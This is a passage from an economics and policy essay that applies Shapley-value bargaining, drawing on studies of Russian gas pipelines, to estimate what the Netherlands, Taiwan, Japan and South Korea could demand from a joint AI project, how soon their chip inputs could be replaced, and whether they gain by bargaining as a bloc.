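These formulas depend on what each group of countries could achieve without the others, which outsiders rarely know. Gas pipelines are an exception, because their routes, capacities and costs are fairly well known. In *Investment Options and Bargaining Power*, Hubert and Ikonnikova (2009) calculated what each group could achieve in supplying Russian gas to north-western Europe in the early 2000s, and compared the shares this implied with what Ukraine and Belarus actually received.

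The seven players are Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Poland, Slovakia, Latvia and Lithuania. No group can export gas without Russia, so Russia has the role that the United States has in the example. Russia's main route, an old Soviet pipeline system through Ukraine, could carry about 70 billion cubic metres a year to the region. A newer pipeline, Yamal 1, ran through Belarus and Poland and could carry 28 billion.

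Russia also had several ways to add capacity. It could modernise the Ukrainian system or lay a second Yamal pipeline beside the first. A pipeline called Bypass would have gone around Ukraine through Belarus, Poland and Slovakia, and another would have gone around Belarus through Latvia and Lithuania. Nord Stream, under the Baltic Sea, would reach Germany without crossing any of these six countries. It was by far the most expensive option, at about twice the capital cost of a second Yamal pipeline per unit of capacity.

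Each country could veto a new pipeline on its own territory. But Poland could not block Yamal 1, because long-term agreements and property law protected Russia's access to it. The table gives the resulting coalition values as percentages of what all seven could earn together.

| Group | Existing pipelines only | New pipelines allowed | What it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0 | 57 | Nord Stream |
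| Russia, Belarus | 51 | 72 | Nord Stream |
| Russia, Belarus, Poland | 51 | 89 | second Yamal pipeline |
| Russia, Belarus, Poland, Slovakia | 51 | 92 | Bypass |
| Russia, Poland, Latvia, Lithuania | 0 | 85 | route around Belarus |
| Russia, Ukraine | 92 | 96 | modernised Ukrainian system |
| Russia, Ukraine, Belarus | 100 | 100 | nothing |

With only the existing pipelines, three countries matter (Russia, Ukraine and Belarus), and they can join in six orders. In the one order where Ukraine joins second, after Russia, it adds 92. In the two orders where it joins last, it raises the value from 51 to 100, adding 49. In the other three, it joins before Russia and adds nothing. Ukraine's average contribution is therefore (92 + 49 + 49)/6, or 31.7. Hubert and Ikonnikova, working from unrounded values, get 31.8% for Ukraine, 11.1% for Belarus and 57.1% for Russia.

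When the groups may build new pipelines, Ukraine's share falls to 10.1% and Belarus's to 4.3%, while Russia's rises to 82.4%. Nobody actually builds any, because Hubert and Ikonnikova set demand at a level where the existing pipelines are enough for all seven countries together. Ukraine loses two-thirds of its share only because Russia and its other partners could build pipelines to replace Ukraine's.

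Nord Stream would help Russia more than Bypass, the cheapest substitute. If Bypass were the only new option, Ukraine's share would drop to 23.5%, but Russia's would rise by just 2.1 percentage points. Belarus, Poland and Slovakia would each gain the same amount, because the pipeline would need all of them. If Nord Stream were the only new option, Ukraine's share would drop to 15.1% and Russia's would rise to 79.7%. By the same logic, a substitute that American companies could make on their own would strengthen the United States more than a somewhat better one that depended on a new partner.

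### Waiting for a substitute

New pipelines take years to build, and until they are ready Ukraine can still shut off most of the exports. Hubert and Ikonnikova therefore take a weighted average of the two situations. Let τ be the delay in years and r the annual discount rate, which measures how much less the countries value money that arrives a year later. An income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/r today. If the same income starts only after τ years, it is worth (1 + r)^−τ as much. A group's average value is then

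(1 − α) × value with existing pipelines + α × value with new ones, where α = (1 + r)^−τ.

For a delay of four years and a discount rate of 10%, α is 0.683. Because the Shapley value is linear, the same weights apply to the shares. Ukraine's share is therefore 0.317 × 31.8% + 0.683 × 10.1%, or about 17.0%. The paper reports 16.8%.

Ukraine's share depends heavily on the two assumptions behind α. It is 20.9% with five years and 15%, and 12.8% with three years and 5%. The delay includes political obstacles as well as construction. A Russian and German consortium announced Nord Stream in late 2005, and the first of its two pipelines opened in late 2011.

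The same weight, α, applies in the five-country example. The *replacement delay*, τ, is the number of years before a substitute is available at scale. If the Dutch input had no substitute for τ years and one with factor s from then on, the Dutch share would be 20 × (1 − αs). At s = 0.6 and a discount rate of 10%, the share is 8 with no delay, 11.8 with a delay of four years, 15.4 with ten and 17.1 with fifteen. A good substitute that is fifteen years away therefore lowers the Dutch share from 20 by less than 3 points.

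This formula assumes that the project runs forever. If it ran for only ten years, a four-year delay would take up much more of its life, and the Dutch share would be 14.2 instead of 11.8. The share would also rise if governments expected the first few years of frontier AI to matter most. They might then in effect discount the future at 30% a year, which would raise the Dutch share to 15.8 even if the project ran forever.

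### What Ukraine and Belarus actually received

Under a 2001 agreement, Ukraine received an average of 25 billion cubic metres of gas a year for carrying Russian exports. It bought another 30 billion at about $40 per thousand cubic metres. Whether this price included a hidden reward for transit depends on what Ukraine would have paid without the transit, which nobody can observe. Hubert and Ikonnikova try $40 and $60 as estimates of that price. If it was $60, Ukraine was saving $600 million a year, enough to buy another 10 billion cubic metres at $60.

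They then divide Ukraine's 25 or 35 billion by all the gas that passed through the two countries or went to them as payment, after deducting a fifth to cover Russia's costs. This puts Ukraine's share at 17.0% to 22.4%. A similar calculation for Belarus, which bought gas at Russia's low domestic price, gives 5.7% to 6.5%.

| | Shapley, existing pipelines | Shapley, new pipelines at once | Shapley, four-year delay | Nucleolus, four-year delay | Estimated from the deals |
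|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 31.8 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 10 | 17.0–22.4 |
| Belarus | 11.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 5.7–6.5 |

The Shapley value with a delay comes close for both countries, but the test is loose. Ukraine's share could be as low as 13.6% if Russia's costs were zero, and as high as 26.9% if they took up a third of the gas. The volumes for Ukraine include gas bound for south-eastern Europe, which the model leaves out. Hubert and Ikonnikova also assume that Russia was not providing cheap gas in return for political favours. Under all of their cost and price assumptions, Ukraine got less than its control of the existing pipelines would suggest, but more than it would have got if Russia could have replaced it immediately.

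The nucleolus gives both transit countries too little. In this model, it gives each of them half of what the complete group would lose without that country. If new pipelines are allowed, the group would lose only 8 without Ukraine, because the others could earn 92 by building Bypass. The Shapley value also counts what Ukraine adds to smaller groups, such as the 39 it adds to Russia alone. If the negotiators had considered only the existing pipelines, the nucleolus would have given Ukraine 24.5%, which is near the estimate. But Hubert and Ikonnikova report that the talks centred on investment plans, and that Russia shelved Bypass as a concession. Even with only the existing pipelines, the nucleolus gives Belarus just 4%.

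In a joint AI project, the nucleolus can give a chokepoint state more than the Shapley value does, the reverse of the gas case. Ukraine and Belarus offered rival routes, whereas Dutch machines and Korean memory are complements. If only the Dutch input is replaceable, with an s of 0.6, the project loses 40 when the Netherlands leaves. The nucleolus gives the Netherlands half of that, or 20, while the Shapley value gives it 8. So the gas evidence supports the Shapley value as a method, but it doesn't show that the nucleolus would give a chokepoint state too little.

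Ukraine and Belarus may have been receiving more than their partners would accept for long. Accounting for the delay, Ukraine's share in the core is at most 20% and Belarus's at most 5%. The estimates for Belarus are above its limit, and so is part of Ukraine's range. Hubert and Ikonnikova suggest this may be why the countries struggled to reach a lasting settlement. Russia cut supplies to Ukraine in January 2006, and another dispute in January 2009 stopped gas on the main transit route for about two weeks.

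### Building a substitute that nobody needs

When Russia and its partners built Nord Stream, existing pipelines could already carry the gas. In *Pipeline Power*, Hubert and Cobanli (2012) asked whether the gain in bargaining power alone could justify building it. They used a larger model that also includes Norway, Turkey and the European importers, and compared each player's Shapley value with and without the new pipeline.

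Nord Stream cuts Ukraine's gains from €2.0 billion a year to €0.6 billion, and Belarus's from €0.6 billion to €0.2 billion. Russia gains €1.5 billion a year, and a group of importers dominated by Germany gains €0.7 billion. Their combined gain of €2.2 billion exceeds the project's annual cost of €1.5 billion, so it pays for itself without delivering any additional gas. The Netherlands, then a large gas producer, loses €0.6 billion because Russian gas can compete more effectively with its own.

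A second substitute for the same transit countries is worth much less. South Stream, a planned pipeline under the Black Sea, would have had almost the same effect as Nord Stream if it had come first. With Nord Stream in place, it would bring its backers only €1.0 billion a year, at a cost of €2.3 billion. Russia's partners in north-western Europe got Nord Stream, while South Stream was cancelled in 2014. In *Gas-Pipelines & Power*, Hubert (2015) takes this match between the model and actual investments as support for the Shapley value. He also reports that under the nucleolus none of these pipelines significantly affects bargaining power. The match is therefore persuasive only if bargaining power was the reason for building Nord Stream, and governments may have had other reasons.

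The members of a joint AI project could face the same temptation. In the five-country example, a substitute with an s of 0.6 would reduce the Dutch share from 20 to 8 even if nobody used it. The other four countries would gain 3 each, or 12 in total. If the substitute cost 5, they would profit only by sharing the cost.

A project's members might also choose the wrong substitute. A country could encourage its partners to invest on its territory and then demand better terms once they could no longer recover the money, which economists call hold-up. According to Hubert and Ikonnikova, when countries cannot commit to future terms, this danger gives Russia a reason to spend too much on expensive options such as Nord Stream and too little on cheap ones such as modernising Ukraine's system. Members of an AI project might similarly prefer an expensive factory at home to a cheaper one in a partner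 country.

### The last few per cent of a market

Governments can observe market shares more easily than replacement factors. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) provides a way to infer replacement factors from market shares. It models a dominant country, or hegemon, that threatens to cut off inputs unless foreign firms and governments meet its demands, which might be for money, trade restrictions or political concessions. The target gives in as long as doing so harms it less than losing the inputs would, so that loss measures the hegemon's power.

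Let ω be the hegemon's share of a country's spending on some kind of import. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers, and a low σ means that switching is hard. If the hegemon withdraws, the effective price of the imports rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)).

The table applies this formula to the two values of σ that Clayton and colleagues use in their main estimates.

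| Hegemon's share (ω) | Goods (σ = 6) | Financial services (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 19 times |
| 95% | 1.8 times | 47 times |
| 99% | 2.5 times | 367 times |

Power rises steeply as control becomes nearly complete, and at 100% the formula gives an infinite price. In the simplified version from Maggiori's *Geoeconomic Pressure* (2026), power is proportional to −log(1 − ω), so a fall in control from 99% to 90% halves it. Writing for a wider audience in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a target facing 95% control must accept whatever the hegemon demands, while at 85% the hegemon's leverage quickly fades. The simplified formula also shows power falling between those two levels, but only by 37%.

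This steepness is consistent with the straight-line relation between s and a country's Shapley value, because it comes from an earlier step, in which a small rival supplier can raise s a lot. But Clayton and colleagues assume that the target is too small to affect world prices, so it can buy as much as it likes from the remaining suppliers. As with HBM, a modest AI project might be able to do this, but one as large as today's industry could not. The model also leaves out the time it takes to build new capacity, which the gas studies show is important.

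Another weakness of the simplified formula is that it multiplies power by the input's share of total spending, which is a poor guide to the importance of EUV machines. A model of chipmaking would need to allow for inputs that are hard to replace with anything from another category, as the full formula can.

Power in this sense is an upper limit on what the hegemon can demand. If the Netherlands could destroy 40 of the project's 100 by leaving, the others would give up at most 40 to keep it. The Shapley value gives it only 8, because the other four are also essential and can threaten to leave too. The Netherlands and the United States would each lose 8 if the other left, with the US share dropping from 23 to 15 and the Dutch share from 8 to 0.

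The same dollar loss hurts a smaller economy more, though, because it is a larger part of that economy. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, measure power by comparing what two countries would lose, relative to the size of their economies, if they stopped trading with each other. They simulate this for all 3,160 pairs among 80 economies. In the median pair, one side loses more than four times as much as the other by this measure, and the United States has the advantage over all 79 of its partners. Most of this imbalance comes from differences in size. Their data divide each economy into only fifty industries, too few to isolate EUV lithography, so the result may understate Dutch power.

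A country that uses its power over others gives them a reason to escape it, as in Japan's dispute with South Korea. Clayton and colleagues recount that Russia developed its own payment system after 2014 and connected to Chinese ones, which helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Chinese firms responded to American controls on chip exports by spending more on research and development. In the simplest version of the theory, every target cuts itself off from the hegemon completely, even though this is wasteful. The hegemon therefore does better if it can credibly promise to demand less. Similarly, if a chokepoint state insists on its full 20 today, its partners may invest in a substitute that leaves it with 8 later.

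## How soon could each chip input be replaced?

A country's bargaining position depends on how soon a halt in its exports would hurt and how long a substitute would take to arrive. The replacement delay measures only the second. If South Korea stopped exporting memory, factories would run short of parts for AI processors within months, but Micron already makes the same kind of memory and could expand. If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines, the ones already in Taiwan and South Korea would still be printing chips the next day, but a second maker of such machines might be more than a decade away.

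### China's attempt to replace ASML

China has the strongest reason to build its own EUV machines, because the Dutch government has blocked ASML from selling it any since 2019. In December 2025 Reuters revealed that China had a prototype. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), former ASML engineers working under false names built it with parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The project aimed to make chips by 2028, but Modern Diplomacy's *The AI Chip Arms Race* (2025) gives 2030 as a more realistic date.

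In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented its own EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports an output of 15 watts, whereas ASML needed about 250 watts for volume production. Langdao Silex promises a commercial version in three to five years. But a light source is only one part of the machine, and *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, a specialist Jo interviewed, says China announced a machine using older deep ultraviolet (DUV) light a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

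China is also still catching up on DUV. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, the most capable type, for testing in 2026. They are meant for 28-nanometre chips, a generation TSMC introduced in 2011. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130.

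AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when China could use EUV in commercial chip production. The American consortium that began commercial EUV development started in 1997, and TSMC first used EUV for 5-nanometre chips 23 years later, in 2020. The same interval would give 2038 for China if its effort began with its 2015 industrial plan, or 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021. The forecast also compares China's prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML needed another 12 to 14 years after that stage, which suggests 2037–2039 for China.

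These dates could be too late. ASML had to find out whether EUV would work, while China knows that it does and has hired people who built it. The 38 forecasters who answered a Metaculus question by DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023), *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?*, put the chance at 80%. But a company could market a machine many years before it could supply the dozens of reliable machines that a joint project would need.

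A project that lost the Netherlands would also start from a much better position than China. The United States has Cymer's light sources. If Germany cooperated, the project could buy mirrors from ZEISS and lasers from TRUMPF, which were already leaders in their fields before EUV development began. TSMC, Samsung and Intel could test the new machine on real wafers. AI Futures Project considers this kind of experience the most valuable thing Chinese toolmakers lack.

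The project would still lack ASML's knowledge of how to make 100,000 parts work together. An article in War on the Rocks calls this "closer to art than to codified science", because engineers at ASML and its suppliers learned it over decades of tests and production failures. Even ORF Middle East, which proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India jointly build a rival to ASML, describes a decade-long programme. Ten years is therefore a reasonable assumption for the five-country example, though it could be wrong by several years in either direction.

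### Other ways to print a chip

The best-funded American venture in this field would not replace ASML. xLight, a Californian start-up chaired by Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, is building a free-electron laser, which produces EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of molten tin. The US government gave it $150 million in June 2026, as the federal standards agency, NIST (2026), announced. xLight was also in talks to raise $350 million from investors, according to Dina (2026), *xLight EUV bet*. But NIST says xLight will demonstrate its laser on existing EUV machines from 2028, and the start-up has been seeking a deal with ASML, judging by the title of Liang (2026), *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*. If xLight succeeds, its laser will replace another American light source inside a Dutch machine, so the Dutch veto will be as strong as before.

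Substrate, a startup in San Francisco, wants to replace ASML. It has built a lithography machine that uses particle acceleration, and it plans to run its own chip factories. Built In's *Semiconductor Startup Substrate Secures $100M at $1B Valuation* reports that it hopes to make chips at scale as soon as 2028. It wants to cut the cost of an advanced wafer from an estimated $100,000 to under $10,000 by the end of the decade, according to van Gerven (2025), in *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*. If this worked, the United States would have a substitute that needed no partner, the same feature that made Nord Stream so useful to Russia. Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) describes success as unlikely. The $100 million Substrate raised is also very little for this purpose, about a third of the price of one of ASML's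 newest machines.

Canon of Japan has a machine that patterns chips without EUV light. Its nanoimprint process presses a patterned stamp into the resist, and Canon (2024) says it can form lines 14 nanometres wide, fine enough for 5-nanometre chips. Canon sent a machine to a research consortium in Texas in 2024 for development work and prototypes. A Chinese start-up makes optical chips with a similar process, but Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, notes a debate over whether nanoimprint can produce enough chips, whether enough of them would work, and whether it can make other kinds of chip. If Canon succeeded, Japan would control another essential input, but it would gain no more than the other three countries from the end of the Dutch veto.

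The most practical stopgap is to make chips with older DUV machines, which must print the finest layers two, three or four times. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, and later used the method for Nvidia's A100, the leading AI processor of 2020. The Chinese foundry SMIC is trying to extend it to 5 nanometres. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, and that as few as 20% of the chips work. The project would therefore keep some of its value without the Netherlands, so treating the Dutch input as a complete veto until a substitute arrives somewhat overstates the Dutch share. The overstatement is limited because ASML also accounts for 90% of shipments of immersion DUV machines, so the other members would have to rely mostly on machines they already owned.

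### How long installed machines would last

A Dutch embargo could cover spare parts as well as new machines. China's experience with DUV suggests how much that would matter. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* explains that China made its first 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines stockpiled from ASML before the export restrictions. Chinese factories have since been upgrading such machines with help from independent engineers and parts from secondary channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*.

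These machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML's own staff often do the work. In *Lithography*, Graphien, a pseudonymous author with decades in the industry, writes that the immersion machines often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a spare part, but that without parts each will eventually become an "idle boat anchor". Third parties can do some of the repairs, but TrendForce doubts that they can fully reproduce the proprietary software and settings. American lawmakers evidently think servicing matters, since they proposed a bill in April 2026 that would further restrict it in China (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*).

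All of this concerns DUV machines. EUV machines are far more complicated and probably need more frequent attention, so a factory with a good stock of parts might keep most of them running for a year or two, though this is a guess. Graphien also suggests that ASML could make an installed machine less accurate with a software update. If the Dutch government could order ASML to do this to TSMC's machines, TSMC would have much less time. A project that wanted to double its production every year would need new machines almost at once, even if the old ones ran perfectly.

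### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC needs several months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips. If Taiwan stopped exports, all the chips in production there would be stuck, and Nvidia would have no new processors to sell once its stocks ran out. Processors already in data centres would keep working, so the project could still train and run models, but it could not expand.

TSMC's factory in Arizona suggests how long replacement might take. Construction began in 2021, and volume production of 4-nanometre chips started about three and a half years later, in late 2024. TSMC already knew the process and could send experienced engineers from Taiwan, but the project could not count on either advantage in an embargo. In 2025 TSMC raised its planned spending in Arizona to $165 billion, for six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, which suggests the cost of replacing even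 part of Taiwan's output.

Asia Times notes that TSMC's plants abroad do not make its most advanced chips. Francois Chih-chung Wu of Taiwan's foreign ministry said in late 2025 that the most advanced chipmaking must stay on the island. This gap matters less for AI, because AI processors tend to use a slightly older process than the newest phone chips. TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, but at that time TSMC still had to send such wafers to Taiwan for packaging. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona but does not plan to start production until 2028.

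Intel and Samsung offer alternatives that do not depend on TSMC. Intel began volume production of its most advanced chips in Arizona in late 2025. Samsung planned to open its factory in Taylor, Texas, in 2024 but postponed it to 2026 because it had too few customers. Tesla later placed a $16.5 billion order. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government support, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027, but it has no commercial record. Before any of the three could make a chip designed for TSMC, Nvidia's engineers would have to adapt the design, which usually takes a year or more. The manufacturer would then have to learn to make the chip with few defects.

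A joint project that needed only a small part of the world's AI processors might manage with these plants in about two years. Five years seems a fair assumption for a project as large as today's industry. That allows for the time TSMC's first Arizona factory took, plus extra time because the members would be building many factories at once with less experienced staff. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) cites recent American and European efforts to attract TSMC's plants as a sign that other countries struggle to create the same conditions on their own.

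### Memory

Losing South Korean memory would hurt as quickly as losing Taiwanese wafers, since an AI processor is useless without HBM. But Micron already sells HBM to the same customers, so the members would not have to develop anything new. The memory chips in an HBM stack are much like those in laptops and phones, so Micron could switch some of its ordinary production to HBM, probably within a year or so, if it could get the equipment for stacking the chips.

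Beyond that, Micron would need new factories. It started building one in Idaho in late 2023, as part of a $15 billion plan, and expects the first wafers in 2027. Micron is based in Idaho but makes much of its most advanced memory in Japan and Taiwan. If Taiwan and South Korea left the project together, it would therefore be a much weaker substitute than you would expect of a US company.

China's CXMT is only now entering the HBM market, and an American-led project would be unlikely to want to replace a South Korean veto with a Chinese one. CXMT could still help indirectly by supplying Chinese customers who would otherwise compete for Micron's output. Meanwhile, the amount of South Korean production to be replaced is growing. South Korea's government, Samsung and SK hynix have announced nearly $600 billion of investment in two new chip plants, according to Asia Times. The estimate of a three-year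 delay assumes that Micron prioritizes HBM and that the US government helps it expand.

### Japanese materials and tools

Japan supplies some things that factories use up and others that they keep. Photoresist spoils after some months, so a factory cannot store several years' supply. Coating tools from Tokyo Electron, like ASML's machines, would keep working as long as the owner could maintain them. Without new mask blanks, a factory could keep printing its existing designs with the masks it has, but it could not make masks for new designs.

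Even after a chipmaker finds another company that can supply one of these materials, it has to run test wafers with the new material, count the defects, adjust its other steps and check that the supplier can deliver the same quality month after month. After Japan restricted exports in 2019, the South Korean company Dongjin Semichem set out to develop an EUV photoresist. Samsung approved it in late 2021, about two and a half years later.

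America's Lam Research has a more radical alternative, a dry photoresist that a machine deposits from a vapour. It replaces both the Japanese liquid and the coating tool, and a large memory maker adopted it for production in early 2025. *Chinese companies unveil a swathe of breakthrough chipmaking innovations at tradeshow*, from Tom's Hardware, mentions Chinese photoresists said to be suitable for EUV, but AI Futures Project finds that China has barely begun research on EUV photoresists and makes under 1% of the photoresist it would need even for older DUV machines. China has made more solid progress in equipment, and by 2024 it had drawn level with Japan in tools that strip away used resist, according to CSET's figures.

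The members would have to replace all of Japan's essential inputs, so the delay would depend on the one that took longest to replace. That might be mask blanks, since both main suppliers are Japanese. A delay of four years allows for an input that is harder to copy than Dongjin's photoresist.

### The shares that follow

Suppose that each substitute, once it arrives, is as good as the original, so that s = 1. With a discount rate r and a delay of τ years, the earlier formula for a delayed substitute becomes

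share = 20 × (1 − (1 + r)^−τ).

A discount rate of 10% is normal for a long investment, while 30% represents an urgent project. In the first two columns of results, only the given country's input can be replaced. In the last two, the members develop substitutes for all four inputs at once, and only the United States is irreplaceable.

| Country | Assumed delay | Only this input replaceable, 10% | Only this input replaceable, 30% | All four replaceable, 10% | All four replaceable, 30% |
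|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10 years | 12.3 | 18.5 | 20.5 | 26.1 |
| Taiwan | 5 years | 7.6 | 14.6 | 8.8 | 16.2 |
| Japan | 4 years | 6.3 | 13.0 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| South Korea | 3 years | 5.0 | 10.9 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| United States | none available | – | – | 59.1 | 33.3 |

At a 10% discount rate, the Netherlands keeps most of its share of 20 because replacing its input would take ten years, while South Korea loses three-quarters of its share. A higher discount rate, which represents a more urgent project, raises all four countries' shares because a late substitute is worth less. It also makes the exact date of a substitute for the Dutch input less important. If a rival to ASML took fifteen years instead of ten, the Dutch share would rise from 12.3 to 15.2 at 10%, but only from 18.5 to 19.6 at 30%.

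The Netherlands gains most when the other inputs are replaceable too. In that case, five countries share the project equally for the first three years. South Korea then loses its veto, followed by Japan a year later and Taiwan a year after that. From the fifth year to the tenth, only the United States and the Netherlands still have vetoes, and each receives half. The Netherlands could therefore end up with slightly more than 20 percent, even though its machine is replaceable, because that machine would be the last to be replaced.

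These figures leave out the first clock. If installed EUV machines kept the project at full value for d years after a Dutch embargo, the Netherlands would have a veto only from then until the substitute arrived. With the other inputs irreplaceable, its share would be

20 × ((1 + r)^−d − (1 + r)^−τ).

With a two-year grace period and a ten-year delay, that is 8.8 at a discount rate of 10% and 10.4 at 30%. At 10%, the Netherlands would still be ahead of Taiwan, with 7.6. At 30%, it would fall behind all three other countries, because its embargo would do no harm in the years that the members cared about most. This is an extreme case, since members in such a hurry would presumably want to expand the project and would need the new machines. But it suggests that Taiwan has the stronger position in a short race and the Netherlands in a long one, with Japan third and South Korea fourth.

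The order of the last two, Japan and South Korea, could almost as easily be reversed. It assumes that at least one Japanese input is harder to replace than Samsung's photoresist was, and that Micron can expand faster than a new supplier of mask blanks can qualify. Taiwan's place ahead of them depends on the size of the project. If Intel, Samsung and the Arizona factory could meet the project's needs within two years, Taiwan's share would fall to 3.5 at 10% and 8.2 at 30%, lower than South Korea's. But a small project could also buy its HBM from Micron almost immediately, which would put South Korea last again.

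AI could shorten all of these delays, and members of a joint project would have some of the world's best AI systems to use on the problem. AI Futures Project lists AI's effect on China's lithography research as an open question. Better models could help design a mirror or diagnose a fault. They would do less to speed up the pouring of concrete in Arizona, or to shorten the months that a test wafer spends in the factory before anyone knows whether the new material worked.

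## Do these countries gain by bargaining as a bloc?

If each of the four chokepoint states holds a veto, bargaining theory predicts that they would get less by sending a single negotiator to Washington than by bargaining separately. Workers form unions to get better terms, so one might expect the reverse.

In the five-country example, the four countries other than the United States get 20 each when they bargain separately, or 80 together. If they merge into a bloc that signs or refuses as a unit, only two veto players remain. The United States then gets 50 and each member of the bloc gets 12.5. Smaller blocs also get less than their members would get by bargaining separately.

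| States in the bloc | Their total if separate | Their total as a bloc | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 50 |

The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that joining a coalition can leave a bargainer worse off, a result known as the joint-bargaining paradox. One explanation is that the members of a coalition give up their separate "rights to talk". *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) interprets this as the right to make proposals, and presents a model in which a coalition makes proposals in proportion to its size. A bloc of four of the five bargainers would then make four-fifths of the proposals and keep its 80, so the paradox disappears.

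The United States seems unlikely to accept this procedure, because it rewards a bloc for recruiting members that contribute nothing. Under Vidal-Puga's formula, one of two veto players could raise its side's share of the total from half to two-thirds by forming a bloc with such a member.

The states also lose by bargaining as a bloc when the inputs are partly replaceable, though they lose less. If all four had a replacement factor of 0.8, the states would get 32.8 separately and 29.5 as a bloc. If ordinary trade would continue after failed talks, leaving the United States with 80, they would get 16 separately and 10 as a bloc.

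### Complements and substitutes

Suppose instead that a project needs memory and can get it from either of two interchangeable suppliers. If the suppliers bargain separately, they get a third of the value in total, like the two interchangeable chipmakers in the earlier example. If they merge, the project can't do without them, and they get half.

South Korea has in effect made this kind of merger already, because one ministry licenses the exports of both Samsung and SK hynix.

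Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found the same pattern in a model of a firm and two groups of workers. The groups form one union if they are substitutes and two if they are complements. For example, an airline's pilots and mechanics can each ground the fleet by striking, so a joint union would replace two separate strike threats with one.

Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, gives a general condition, which covers the Shapley value. It depends on how much more two members, i and j, add to a group S together than they would add separately:

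v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

Whether two players gain by merging depends on the value a group can produce with both of them, minus its value with only the first, minus its value with only the second, plus its value with neither. The pair gains by merging if the presence of other players reduces this number, and loses if it increases it. For the Netherlands and Taiwan, the number is 0 when no other country is present and 100 when the other three are, so they do better separately. For the two memory suppliers, it is 0 without the buyer and 100 − 100 − 100 + 0 = −100 with it, so they do better merged.

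### What could make a bloc worthwhile

All of this assumes that a merger changes only the number of negotiators. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find that coalitions are unprofitable in "pure" bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but can be profitable in other situations. One such situation is when the members could achieve something together without the outsider. Vidal-Puga discusses an example with two players who could each earn 1 alone. They gain from negotiating as a unit if they could earn 2.5 as a pair, but lose if they could earn only 2. The countries would therefore have a better case for forming a bloc if together they could build a respectable AI system without the United States.

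A bloc might also make the threat of an embargo more believable. If p is the probability that failed talks would lead to an embargo, the four states get 16 + 64p by bargaining separately and 10 + 40p as a bloc. If p is 10% when they bargain separately, they get 22.4, and a bloc does better only if it raises p above 31%. If p is already above 53% when they bargain separately, they would lose by forming a bloc even if it made an embargo certain after failed talks.

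*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that a small group of democracies form a coalition before striking a deal with the United States, because this would give them "greater bargaining power". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. The coalition would include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, but not Taiwan.

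If the inputs were all irreplaceable, these countries would do worse by bargaining as a bloc. Suppose that Taiwan kept selling to everyone and Germany had no veto of its own. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would get 75 between them if they negotiated separately, but the whole coalition would get only 50. However, nobody today expects the Dutch government to cut off the American AI industry by itself. When separate threats have almost no credibility, a bloc needs to raise p only to about 15% to come out ahead. MacAskill argues that governments would consider extreme threats if they believed AGI was close and feared total disempowerment. This is plausible if the coalition would really act together.

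He also wants the coalition to restrain American power. A bloc makes more sense for that than for getting more money, at least once the project exists and its members vote. In the simplest case in *The Bargaining Advantages of Combining with Others* (2009), three people divide a sum by majority vote. Each can expect a third in the long run, but two who always vote together win every time. The same countries might therefore do best by negotiating the treaty separately and voting together afterwards. However, MacAskill's proposal gives the United States 52% of the votes, so a voting bloc could stop the United States only on major decisions, which need a larger majority.

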